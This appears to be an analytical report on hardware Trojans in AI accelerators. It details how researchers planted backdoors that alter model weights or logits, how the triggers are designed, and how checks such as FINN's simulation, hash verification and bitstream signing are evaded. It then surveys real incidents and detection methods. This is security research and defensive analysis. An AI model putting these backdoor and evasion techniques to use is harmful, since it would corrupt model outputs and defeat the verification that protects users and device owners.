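The second stage begins when the attacker obtains the trained model from a deployed device. The circuit can store only a few weights, but ordinary backdoors change hundreds or thousands. Warnecke and colleagues therefore search for a list of weight changes δ that minimises

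$$\sum_{x \in F} \Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta+\delta}(x),\, y_s\big) + \ell\big(f_{\theta+\delta}(x+T),\, y_t\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_p$$

Here θ stands for the original weights, *F* is a set of stop-sign photos and *T* is the trigger pattern. The loss ℓ measures how far an answer is from the desired one. The first term rewards the model for still recognising ordinary stop signs ($y_s$), and the second rewards it for answering "right of way" ($y_t$) when the trigger is present. The last term penalises changes to the weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

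The search changes only the last layer, and the team designed the trigger to excite one neuron strongly, so most of the changes involve that neuron's connections. They then applied the changes one by one, largest first, until the trigger worked 90% of the time, and dropped the rest. The attacker doesn't need the training data. The team used 30 photos of stop signs they took in their own city.

The choice of *p* strongly affects the results. The penalty counts the changed weights when *p* = 0 and adds up the sizes of the changes when *p* = 1. When *p* = 2, it measures the overall length of the changes, which penalizes large changes most. The table shows the results for a trigger that covers 6.25% of the image.

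| Penalty | Weights changed | Weights changed after quantisation | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (an earlier method) | 60 | 60 | 0.11 |
| *p* = 0 | 2 | 43,739 | 0.48 |
| *p* = 1 | 7 | 7 | 0.00 |
| *p* = 2 | 12 | 12 | 0.00 |

Minimising the number of changed weights gives the smallest backdoor in software, but that backdoor is useless on the chip because its two changes are so large that they alter the quantisation of all the other weights. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1. An 8-bit format divides this range into 255 steps of about 0.0008, so a weight of 0.05 becomes the integer 64. If the backdoor raises one weight to 0.3, the range and the steps both double, and the same 0.05 becomes 32. The Trojan would then have to replace nearly the whole layer, so the team chose *p* = 1.

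The trigger also has to be fairly large. With *p* = 1, a trigger covering 1% of the image required 617 changes, while one covering 6.25% required seven. The larger trigger is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the image, so on a 60-centimetre sign that filled the picture, it would be a 15-centimetre square. People could easily see it but might take it for a sticker.

### What happened on the board

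In the third stage, the attacker loads the backdoor into the dormant circuit. The researchers first had to locate the roughly 30 weights it would change. Xilinx's tools store compiled weights in a proprietary file, in a different order from the one used in memory. The researchers worked out the file's format and the memory order by compiling their own models and loading test patterns. A real attacker would also have to do this work, which a simulation would have skipped.

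The researchers then loaded the replacement weights through a new bitstream, without building the hidden programming interface that their scenario calls for. In BIFOLD's *Machine Learning Backdoors in Hardware* (2024), Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, says the team "developed a deployment mechanism" for configuring the backdoor from outside the hardware. In the experiment, that mechanism was the bitstream update.

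In the fourth stage, the victim runs the genuine model. Each time the accelerator loads data, the circuit checks whether the source address is on its list. If it is, the circuit substitutes its own data before the original reaches the on-chip memory. It replaces whole 16-byte lines instead of single weights, which keeps the logic simple. Even if all 30 changed weights were in different lines, the replacement lines would take up only 480 bytes.

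The backdoor was weaker on the board than in software. Before quantisation, seven changes gave a 90% success rate, but afterwards it took 30 changes to reach 78.15%, and even 100 changes raised the rate only to about 83%. The paper's abstract says the backdoor works "reliably", which is generous when the 30-change version fails on more than one in five triggered signs. But a car sees a sign in many frames as it approaches, so the attacker gets many tries. Even if the car took a majority vote over the frames, the attacker would usually win, unless the failures cluster on particular signs.

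The backdoor barely reduced ordinary accuracy. The clean model scored 97.43% in software and 94.49% after quantisation. The backdoored one scored 94.42%, or about four fewer correct images in a test set of roughly 6,300. The altered accelerator's circuit was 0.24% larger and needed no extra clock cycles.

Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 changes as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this percentage seems to refer only to the last layer, since 30 is 0.069% of the 43,739 weights in the table above. They don't give the size of the whole model, a VGG-16 network with 200 × 200-pixel inputs and layers of 1,024 neurons near the end. A standard network of that shape has about 35 million weights, so the attack changed roughly one weight in a million.

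### Why the model's hash stays valid

A hash is a short value computed from all the bytes of a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. A careful device maker stores the hash of the approved model and has the device check the model file against it before loading. This attack changes the weights only between main memory and the accelerator's buffer, and the accelerator never writes the changed weights back. The file and the copy in main memory are therefore genuine, and the check succeeds even if the device repeats it while the model runs. To hash the weights that the multipliers use, the device maker would need a circuit inside the accelerator, but the attacker designed the accelerator.

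On an FPGA, however, the replacement weights arrived in a new bitstream, a file whose hash differs from that of the old one. A device that accepts only bitstreams signed by its maker should reject it. Warnecke and colleagues argue that such protection is hard to apply correctly and cite several attacks that broke it.

### The second visit

According to Warnecke and colleagues, the attacker could gain the second access, to the finished device, through a routine inspection at a workshop, a break-in, remote access or a compromised software update. One objection is that someone with such access could replace the model or the car's software instead. On an FPGA, they could even load a complete Trojan at that point, without having planted anything earlier.

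The planted circuit is useful mainly against a victim who checks software carefully. It also lets an attacker put the same harmless-looking circuit into every car and arm only a few. The second access may be easier for a supplier that also ships the accelerator's drivers and updates, because it already has a legitimate way in. For a core vendor with no contact with the finished product, gaining that access is probably harder than planting the circuit.

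Updating the model can also undo the attacker's work. Warnecke and colleagues retrained three other image classifiers slightly, for 20 rounds, and inserted the backdoor after each round. The backdoor's average success rates were between 79% and 92%, so small changes to the weights did little to weaken it. But this was a software test, and on a device an update may also move the weights to new addresses. Someone would then have to reprogram the circuit.

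### FINN-Tro: tampering with the compiler

FINN-Tro, from September 2026, doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it avoids the second visit. The FINN compiler writes C++ code for each layer, which another tool then turns into a circuit. Ahmed and colleagues suggest the attacker could be a rogue employee or someone who tampers with one of the compiler's components. The altered compiler marks the network's last layer and adds a few lines to that layer's code. The network file and the trained weights stay the same, so comparing them before and after compilation doesn't reveal the attack.

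The trigger is a counter of inferences. In periodic mode, the Trojan acts on every *N*-th inference and then resets the counter. In persistent mode, it acts from the *N*-th inference onwards. One payload adds a large number to the logit of a chosen class so that the class is predicted, a second subtracts a large number so that it is not, and a third swaps the logits of two classes.

Ahmed and colleagues set *N* to 5 and the number to 255, and used class 3 as the target for adding and subtracting. They ran a clean design and six altered ones for each of two small networks on a PYNQ-Z1 board. Each weight and activation in both networks had only two possible values.

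| Payload | When it acts | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean design) | Never | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise class 3 | Every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise class 3 | From the fifth image on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two classes | Every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two classes | From the fifth image on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower class 3 | Every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
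| Lower class 3 | From the fifth image on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Simple arithmetic predicts most of these numbers. If the Trojan forces every fifth answer to class 3, four-fifths of the MNIST images keep their 92.96% accuracy and the rest fall to about 10%, which gives 76.4% overall, close to the 76.20% measured on the board. A permanent swap makes nearly all the answers wrong for two of the ten classes, which is about a fifth of the total. The experiment therefore taught the researchers little about the payloads' effects, but it showed that the extra code survives all the later steps of compilation and doesn't force a slower clock.

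The slowest altered design processed 3.5% fewer images per second than the clean one. Most of the altered designs have slightly lower power figures than the clean ones. Added logic can't cause that, so the power figures are evidently too imprecise to reveal a Trojan of this size.

### Why FINN's own check misses it

FINN checks the generated design by simulating it and comparing the output with a reference. According to Ahmed and colleagues, this check accepts only one input at a time and resets the design's state for each run. Each run therefore raises the counter only from 0 to 1, so the Trojan stays inactive and the output matches. Even if an engineer repeated the check with a thousand different images, the count would never reach 5, because the counter resets each time and the trigger doesn't depend on the image.

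A test of the finished board would expose this version almost at once. In a run of 1,000 images, the persistent variants act on 996. The mildest variant, which lowers class 3 on every fifth image, reduces accuracy by only 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and might pass a test that measures only accuracy. A tester who compared each answer with the software model's would still find it. Ahmed and colleagues chose *N* = 5 for the demonstration and say an attacker could use a larger number.

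A larger *N* also delays the attack once the chip is in use. The CIFAR-10 design processes 1,995 images per second, so an hour of testing covers about 7.2 million. A camera that delivers 30 images per second takes almost three days to produce as many. If the attacker sets *N* at 100 million, a tester has to run the board for 14 hours to reach it, but the camera has to run continuously for 39 days. An ordinary counter also resets when the power goes off. The attack could therefore suit a security camera that runs for months, but the count would never reach *N* in a car that its owner switches off every night.

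Ahmed and colleagues conclude that widely used verification methods are insufficient, but they tried only FINN's built-in checks. Their result is a good argument for testing long sequences without a reset, but it is less informative about design teams that already do so.

### Two different attackers

| | Weight swap in the DPU | FINN-Tro |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker works | Design files, then the deployed device | The compiler that generates the accelerator |
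| Knowledge of the model | The weights and their addresses | None |
| What sets off the wrong answer | A pattern in the image | The number of inferences so far |
| Who can be the victim | A chosen car at a chosen sign | Whoever uses the device when the count is reached |

The weight swap gives the attacker much more control than FINN-Tro does. The attacker can choose which car to arm and which sign to put the sticker on, and everyone else's car keeps working. A FINN-Tro attacker who hasn't seen the model can't tell whether class 3 is a stop sign or a speed limit. The FINN-Tro attack is enough to sabotage a product, but hardly enough to harm a particular person.

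Each attack is realistic in a different respect. The DPU attack targets a commercial product running a road-sign model of plausible size for a car, but the attacker has to succeed at each of four stages. The FINN-Tro experiment uses small teaching networks, but tampering with a software package is a familiar crime that requires no contact with a chip factory or the finished device. FINN is open source, so a careful user could compare the installed compiler with the published code. This would reveal an altered copy, but not malicious code that a contributor had added to the official version.

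### From FPGA to ASIC

Neither team made a custom chip. Warnecke and colleagues argue that their attack "carries easily over to ASICs" and point out that Google's TPU is similar in architecture to the DPU. Their argument is convincing for the swapping logic, because comparing an address and choosing between two sources of data are routine operations in any digital circuit. An ASIC that fetches its weights from outside the chip could do both as the weights arrive.

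An ASIC has no bitstream to update, so programming the circuit would require writable memory for the replacement weights and a secret interface for filling it. Warnecke and colleagues call this programmability strictly necessary for a universally usable attack. The interface would take up space, and an engineer who read the design might ask what it was for. The 0.24% figure leaves out this interface and counts the building blocks of an FPGA, which don't convert directly into chip area.

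FINN-Tro's circuit might be easier to move to an ASIC because it needs no programming. The attacker can fix its count and target class before manufacture. But FINN produces designs for FPGAs, and a team preparing an ASIC would normally test the design for much longer before paying for production, because it can't correct mistakes afterwards. If the circuit went undetected, it would be harder to remove than one in an FPGA, because the owner would have to replace the chip instead of loading a clean bitstream.

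### From road signs to language models

Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* notes that the kinds of accelerators HAMLOCK targets now run language models too, though HAMLOCK was tested only on image classifiers. The DPU attack has not been tested on language models either. The language-model accelerators that Das and colleagues describe also have load engines, and so have the same weak point as the DPU. The circuit would have to swap the weights again for every token the model generates, which it could do by matching the same addresses each time. Some of these accelerators compress weights, which would make the swap harder because the replacements would have to fit the compressed format.

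It is much less clear whether a handful of weights can hold a useful backdoor in a language model. Warnecke and colleagues' results on larger image models are mixed. Five changes were enough in a face-recognition network with more than 10 million weights in its final layer. But three road-sign networks with wider final layers than VGG-16 needed 499 to 654 changes, compared with 80 for VGG-16 with a trigger of the same size. A trigger made of words also can't be tuned as finely as one made of pixels, so it may not excite a single neuron as strongly.

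FINN-Tro's method would be easy to apply to a language model's logits, but hard to use effectively. Permanently raising one token's score would make the model repeat that token, which users would notice within seconds. Swapping the scores of "yes" and "no" would be subtler and require only the model's numbered list of tokens, but nobody has reported trying it on an accelerator. Ahmed and colleagues cite recent Trojans in transformer accelerators that severely reduced accuracy, which is easier than making a model write what the attacker wants.

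## What has been found in chips and systems in use

All the attacks described so far come from researchers who tampered with their own designs and boards. Amgain and colleagues concede a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" for deep-learning accelerators. That doesn't rule out isolated cases, but they name none. As precedents, they cite backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and secure-boot modules. The best-known precedents all involve hardware other than deep-learning accelerators, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

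### The ProASIC3 and its undocumented key

The ProASIC3 is a family of FPGAs from the American firm Actel, with versions for military use. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs published *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. They sent commands to the chip's JTAG port, an interface for testing and programming, and found functions that Actel hadn't documented. A secret key protected these functions, and the researchers extracted it through a side channel. According to their paper, someone with the key could read the chip's protected configuration, reprogram its other keys or permanently damage it.

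Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security. It said the key gave access to an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which was disabled in all shipped devices. The security researcher Robert Graham also thought a leftover debugging feature was the most likely explanation. He saw no evidence for the claim in some news reports that China had planted it.

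There is good evidence that the chip had undocumented functions, but little evidence about why. Chip makers need a way to test their products, and they might hide the test commands behind a secret key to keep customers out, although this is poor protection. A dishonest designer's backdoor would probably look the same. The motive matters less to the chip's owner than the access, because an attacker who could rewrite the FPGA's configuration could install a Trojan in any accelerator it contained.

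Amgain and colleagues also mention Thrangrycat, a flaw in Cisco's secure-boot hardware that the firm Red Balloon Security disclosed in 2019. An intruder with administrator rights could alter the bitstream of the FPGA that checks a device's start-up software. By all accounts, Cisco introduced the flaw by mistake. But it shows that an outsider can sometimes reconfigure an FPGA in a finished product, which is the second kind of access that Warnecke and colleagues' attack on the DPU requires.

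### Supermicro and a counterfeit wallet

The most famous allegation, which also has the weakest public evidence, appeared in Bloomberg Businessweek in October 2018. *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese agents had arranged for factories to add a tiny chip to server motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian company. It cited 17 unnamed people and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chip was supposedly connected to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators control a server remotely.

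Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An investigations firm hired by Supermicro examined the company's boards and found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, later said publicly that he had doubts about the story. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021, but neither article presented an altered board for others to examine.

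The story is poor evidence about dishonest designers because nobody has confirmed it and it describes a different attacker, a factory that added a part to someone else's board. The customer could in principle find such a part by comparing the board with its drawings.

Criminals have tampered with hardware on a smaller scale. In 2023, the security firm Kaspersky examined a counterfeit Trezor wallet, a device that stores the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. Someone had replaced the microcontroller and altered its software so that the wallet generated keys the thieves already knew. The physical evidence is much better than in the Supermicro case. The missing money also gave the owner an obvious reason to investigate. If an AI device copied a prompt or misread a single road sign, its owner might not open it to check.

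### Accelerators that obey the wrong program

Researchers have also found serious weaknesses in AI hardware whose designers appear to be honest. *Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) studied accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found that a malicious program could misuse six of the seven to do things the operating system would normally forbid.

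This is called a confused-deputy attack, in which someone tricks a more privileged component, the deputy, into using its privileges for them.

On an ordinary computer, the operating system gives each program its own page table, which translates the addresses the program uses into locations in physical memory. If a photo app asks for an address outside its table, the processor refuses, so the app can't read a banking app's data. Danduri's slides, also titled *Speed Kills*, explain why this protection fails when an accelerator is involved:

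1. A program writes commands for the accelerator into memory that both can access. The commands specify where the accelerator should read its inputs and where it should write the results.
2. The driver, the part of the operating system that controls the accelerator, passes the commands on.
3. The accelerator translates the addresses with a page table of its own and carries out the commands.

The accelerator uses one page table for all programs and cannot identify which program sent a command. A photo app could therefore instruct it to read from a banking app's memory and write to the photo app's memory. Danduri points out that programs could still reach one another's data even if the vendor protected the operating system's memory.

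Checking each command takes time, so the vendors let programs write commands directly into shared memory and gave the accelerator access to whole regions of memory in advance. The program that sends malicious commands can be a legitimate one that an attacker has taken over. Danduri says the exploit in his demonstration required corrupting only four bytes of a program's stack, the memory where it keeps temporary data.

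Danduri and Machiry estimate that the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and 100 million devices. These numbers measure how widely the vulnerable accelerators are used, and the study reports no real victims. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

One fix is for the driver to check every command before passing it on. Danduri says this might require vendors to open up the closed-source code that builds the commands. Another fix is for the accelerator to have the main processor check whether an address is allowed. Danduri and Machiry propose a defence that validates accesses on demand. In a simulator, it added about 15% to the running time. They call this minimal, but it may matter to vendors who left out the checks to save time.

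The study also gives more reason to worry about malicious accelerators, because many accelerators can evidently reach far more memory than inference requires. A hidden circuit might therefore be able to read other programs' data as well as the model's. This access could also make stolen data easier to extract, because on the affected chips an ordinary app might be able to collect prompts that a Trojan had copied into main memory.

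### Changing a model through the data centre's own equipment

In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium showed that an intruder can change a model's answers by altering its weights in a server's memory. The experiment, which CNN reported in a story carried by Scripps News, used an NVIDIA computing platform. In one test, the altered model assigned a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

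The attacker generally needs network access to either the BMC, which Bloomberg's story was about, or the data processing unit (DPU), a separate chip that handles tasks such as networking and encryption for a server. (This DPU is unrelated to the Xilinx accelerator core of the same name.) Certain security settings also have to be switched off. The attacker can then read and change the server's memory directly from the DPU. According to Eclypsium, this takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

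NVIDIA told CNN that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know. It said strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that this depends on how customers configure and use the protections, which is compatible with NVIDIA's statement. FitzPatrick, who had doubted the Supermicro story, reviewed the findings for CNN and saw no reason to doubt them. He said the method was fundamentally the same as that of other attacks that use direct memory access.

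The experiment is therefore believable, but it is hard to judge how well the attack works in general. CNN's report omits the model's name, the number of weights Eclypsium changed, and how often the altered model gave the wrong answer. Eclypsium also sells products that protect against attacks on hardware and firmware, so it benefits from the attention.

*Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, by Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael, describes how they bypassed the secure-boot check on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 data processing unit. They then installed a bootkit, malicious software that loads before the operating system, and used it to attack the server's memory. NVIDIA says that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the security policies its BlueField products enforce. That claim is mainly about an attacker who has taken over the server. BlueField's isolation from the server helps against such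 an attacker, but not against one who has taken over the BlueField chip itself.

Other researchers have changed weights without this equipment by using Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads rows of memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, a Rowhammer attack that flipped a single bit in the exponent of a weight on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. In a common 16-bit number format, the weight 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110. Flipping the first bit gives 11110, which changes the weight to 32,768.

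Two teams have since used Rowhammer on NVIDIA cards to take control of the whole computer. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that bit flips in the graphics memory gave them full access to the main processor's memory. The attack works only if the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which memory each device can access, is off. Schneier describes off as the default setting, so many buyers may never switch it on.

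An IOMMU offers much less protection against a dishonest accelerator designer. It can stop the accelerator from reading a banking app's memory, but it has to let the accelerator read the model's weights. Repeated checks of the weights in memory could detect what Eclypsium did, but not a change inside the accelerator.

### Easier ways to attack a model

These findings give sceptics a good argument. An attacker who can change a model's weights in under a minute has little reason to spend months getting a circuit into a chip. The attacker would also have to wait until after manufacture to find out whether the Trojan worked, and couldn't easily correct a mistake.

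Someone who wants a model to misbehave can also publish an altered one and wait for people to download it. Amgain and colleagues call such backdoors "exceptionally easy" to show that half of their own attack is realistic. But since an altered model can be enough by itself, the other half is worth the extra effort only against a victim who scans models for backdoors.

Stealing users' prompts can be even easier. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* relays an Ars Technica report on an experiment by HD Moore, a security researcher at Dragos. Moore sent AI services almost two million requests containing bait, such as working login keys for Amazon's cloud. Each piece of bait went to only one provider, so anyone who later used it must have got it from that provider or from someone who handled the request on the way.

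The experiment found signs of a break-in at at least three hosting providers. The thieves used hundreds of the keys, some within hours, to make tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. Moore also concluded that some resellers had logged prompts and passed them on to people who used the keys. In some cases, the provider had rejected the request before the model ran, so the thieves must have copied those prompts before they reached an accelerator.

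Moore's method would also work against a leaking accelerator, since it works wherever in the chain the leak is. But it only catches thieves who use the bait. A criminal will probably try a stolen key, whereas an intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's prompts may not use it.

A dishonest designer can also leave out a security check, which is easier to deny than inserting a Trojan. The accelerators that Danduri and Machiry studied let programs read memory they shouldn't. Everyone assumes the vendors were simply in a hurry, which is very likely right, but a product whose vendor had left out the check on purpose might look no different. A comparator that detects one particular value and overrides a logit would be much harder to explain. A rational designer might therefore avoid the kind of circuit that most of the research is about, at least if they only want access to data.

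### What a circuit offers in return

The main advantage of a circuit is that it lasts. The table compares how long different changes would survive if the owner didn't know about them. The comparison is for an ASIC accelerator, because loading a clean bitstream would remove a circuit from an FPGA.

| What the attacker changed | After a restart | After a model update | After a clean installation of all software and firmware |
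|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The model file | Still there | Gone if the new model is clean | Still there if the owner reuses the file |
| Firmware of a data processing unit | Still there | Still there | Gone |
| A circuit that changes logits | Still there | Usually still works | Still works |
| A circuit that swaps chosen weights | Still there | May need reprogramming | Still works with the same model |

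Eclypsium's method takes less than a minute, so an intruder who still has network access can repeat it after a restart. A planted circuit's durability matters when the victim has found the intruder and shut them out, or when the system has no outside connection. Few victims are that careful, but those who are, such as armed forces and intelligence services, are the ones a state would most want to attack. Because easier attacks exist, a planted circuit is unlikely in most products, but it remains possible in the few where it would be most valuable.

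### How much the lack of known cases proves

The lack of confirmed cases would be reassuring if many people examined chips for Trojans. Suppose there are *N* accelerator designs in use and a fraction *p* of them contain a Trojan. Independent engineers examine a fraction *e* of all designs closely and find a Trojan, if there is one, with probability *d*. If the designs are independent of one another, the probability that nobody finds anything is

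$$P = (1 - p\,e\,d)^N$$

The true values are unknown, but made-up ones show how strongly the answer depends on *e*, the share of designs examined. If 1% of 1,000 designs were altered, there would be about ten Trojans. With a detection rate of 50%, engineers who examined 2% of the designs would have a 90% chance of finding none. If they examined half, that chance would fall to 8%.

Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that 1% of designs contain a Trojan and that none do. If engineers then examine 2% of the designs and find no Trojans, the probability that 1% contain one only falls from 50% to about 48%. If they examine half and find none, it falls to about 8%. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against very common Trojans, because if 30% of designs contained one, examining 2% of the designs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

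A Trojan might also be discovered through the damage it does, though Amgain and colleagues think this is unlikely. They argue that a rare wrong answer would look like a random hardware fault, so investigators would have to rule out an ordinary failure before anyone suspected sabotage. This is convincing for a single error but less so for an attack used repeatedly, because faults that always occur when the same sticker is in view are not random. Engineers who kept the camera images could replay them on the device and on a trusted copy of the model, and the answers would differ.

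Theft of data leaves fewer traces than wrong answers, and one designer got away with it for decades. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its products so that the agencies could read customers' messages. Journalists had reported suspicions in the 1990s, and the company had denied them.

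Crypto AG sold encryption, so weakening its products let its owners read messages they intercepted from a distance. An accelerator designer would have to find another way to get the data out. The operation also took two intelligence services with a great deal of money and patience. But it shows that customers don't always expose a dishonest supplier quickly. Many of Crypto AG's customers were governments with their own cryptographers, whereas a company that buys an accelerator for a camera or a car rarely employs anyone to look for hidden circuits.

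## Tests for finding malicious logic in a design or chip

Engineers can look for a hardware Trojan by running the design, proving properties of it, reading its source code, measuring its power use and timing, or photographing the finished chip. The buyer of a closed IP core often lacks the materials these methods require. The core arrives encrypted or as a finished layout, so the buyer can build it into a chip but can't read it.

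| Method | What the tester needs | Does the buyer of a closed core have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | A working chip or simulation, and the correct answers | Yes, with a trusted copy of the model |
| Formal verification | A readable circuit description or netlist, and exact rules for correct behaviour | Usually not |
| Code inspection | Readable source code | No |
| Power and timing measurement | Chips known to be clean | No, because every chip contains the same core |
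| Imaging | A chip to destroy and a trustworthy layout | A chip, but not a trustworthy layout |

### The odds of hitting a trigger

In a functional test, the tester compares the chip's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The hard part is setting off the Trojan. If the trigger is one particular pattern of *k* bits and the tester tries random patterns, the chance *p* of a match per trial and the chance *P* of at least one match in *n* trials are

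$$p = 2^{-k}, \qquad P = 1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

For a 24-bit pattern, *p* is about 6 in 100 million. A tester needs about 17 million trials on average, and 50 million for a 95% chance of a match. A chip that processes a billion patterns per second runs 50 million trials in 0.05 seconds, while a simulation that processes 10,000 per second takes almost an hour and a half. Each extra bit doubles the number of trials needed, so a 64-bit pattern takes the 585 years mentioned earlier, even at a billion trials per second.

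Short triggers are also risky for the attacker, because an accelerator processes so much data that it could activate one by accident. A hidden circuit that compared a 24-bit pattern with a million random values per inference would activate about once every 17 inferences. Real activations aren't random, so an attacker who knows the model can choose a value it rarely produces, but one who doesn't would probably need a longer pattern.

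Random inputs don't help detect a Trojan triggered by a counter like FINN-Tro's, which ignores the input and restarts after every reset. If the Trojan waits for 2<sup>50</sup> clock cycles, a chip running at one billion cycles per second would reach that count in 13 days, which is longer than a factory tests a single chip but well within a device's lifetime. A simulation at 10,000 cycles per second would take about 3,600 years.

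Triggers based on internal activations are hard to reach because the tester chooses only the input, and which input produces a particular value in a hidden layer depends on the weights. A test contractor who checks the accelerator with made-up weights may never produce that value. The larger version of HAMLOCK is triggered when three neurons all have unusually high outputs. If each neuron reached its threshold for one ordinary image in a thousand, independently of the others, all three would do so for one image in a billion. Many chips have scan chains, test circuitry that lets an engineer write values directly into internal registers, but the engineer still has to guess which values to write.

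Testers can improve their odds of finding malicious logic by aiming for rare events instead of trying random inputs. *COVERT* (2026) uses language models and knowledge of existing processor designs to write programs that provoke rare events in ready-made processors. It doesn't need a clean chip for comparison. The same approach might work for accelerator triggers based on control signals, such as repeated access to one address. It is less promising against a trigger that depends on one model's reaction to one sticker, because a general list of rare events wouldn't include that reaction.

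### Proving that a circuit follows its rules

Formal verification software works out mathematically whether a circuit can ever break a stated rule. For very small circuits, a tester can instead try every possible input. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. A multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit that adds a 32-bit running total as a third input has about 280 trillion combinations, which a chip could try in a little over three days at a billion per second. This test is conclusive only if the output depends on those inputs alone. If someone has hidden a counter in the MAC unit, the tester has to try every combination at every value of the counter.

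A circuit with *n* bits of storage can be in up to 2<sup>n</sup> states, and the buffer of the small NVDLA version alone holds about a million bits. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) lists this explosion in the number of states as the main limitation of formal methods. Verification tools can avoid listing every state. Bounded model checking, for example, considers all possible inputs but only for a limited number of clock cycles. A check that covers the first 50 cycles after a reset can find malicious logic triggered by a rare input pattern, but not logic that a counter triggers after a million cycles.

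The software also checks only the rules that someone has written. A rule that every result must arrive within 100 cycles would not expose HAMLOCK's circuit, but a rule that a logit may depend only on the last layer's inputs and weights would, because the circuit connects earlier neurons to a logit.

The NVDLA study by Hasan and colleagues shows what engineers can do with open source code. Their AI-assisted workflow traced the missing access check to a single line that keeps the module's "ready" signal always on. It then generated tests to confirm the problem and suggested fixes, such as turning the signal on only after an authorisation check. The missing check is a weakness rather than a Trojan, but an engineer with only an encrypted core couldn't have found the line in either case.

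### Language models as code inspectors

An engineer who can read the source code doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the code that compares signals against it is written there. Reading a large design line by line is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. In *LLM for SoC Security* (2023), GPT-4 detected Trojans with 81% accuracy after the researchers removed giveaway words such as "trigger" from the code.

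The figure in TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* comes from PEARL, a University of Missouri system. PEARL uses general-purpose models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V2 to check whether a design contains a Trojan, sometimes with one or more worked examples in the prompt. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. A success rate is hard to judge without knowing how many clean designs the system wrongly flagged. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the team also wants AI to rewrite malicious logic before a chip goes to the factory, which would add another program that can alter the design.

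In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model trained on circuit descriptions to turn each design, and each line of its code, into a list of numbers. Separate classifiers then used these numbers to predict whether the design contained a Trojan and which lines belonged to it. To get enough examples, the team had GPT-4.1 insert four types of Trojan into about 4,000 clean designs, which produced more than 17,000 altered designs. They removed comments and variable names that would have given the Trojans away.

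The best versions of TrojanLoC missed about 1% of the designs that contained Trojans, and about 99% of the designs they flagged did contain one. But about 80% of the designs in the test contained Trojans, while in practice almost all designs are presumably clean. The published figures imply that TrojanLoC flagged roughly 4% of the clean designs. At that rate, if one design in a thousand contained a Trojan, scanning 100,000 designs would produce about 99 correct warnings and 4,000 false ones.

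The location of the malicious lines is more useful than the warning. When TrojanLoC ranked the lines of a design by how suspicious they were, the Trojan's lines were consistently in the top 3–5%. The designs average only about 110 lines, so an engineer would have to read about half a dozen. In a design of 100,000 lines, the same share would narrow the search to 3,000 to 5,000 lines.

*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot of the same name that answers questions from a library of 28,221 papers and runs verification software on designs that users upload. The team tested it on a small encryption circuit with a hidden Trojan, which waits for three particular bytes in a row and then leaks the secret key through a status light. The chance of triggering the Trojan at random is about six in a hundred million per cycle, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware security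 AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors*, but VeriChat didn't have to trigger it by chance because it could read the circuit's code.

VeriChat first found that the circuit had more memory elements than its function required. It then simulated the circuit with the exact trigger, which showed the key leaking over eight cycles, and used bounded model checking to prove that the leak was possible. Extra memory elements would be a much weaker clue in an accelerator, which legitimately contains huge numbers of them. The paper's headline score of 87.73% refers to the chatbot's written answers and is not a detection rate.

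### Who planted the Trojans

VeriChat found a Trojan that its own developers had planted, and TrojanLoC used one language model, GPT-4.1, to write all of its Trojans. A classifier trained on TrojanLoC's examples may partly learn GPT-4.1's coding style, which differs from a human attacker's. Other detectors rely on Trust-Hub, a public collection of hand-made Trojans that attackers can also study.

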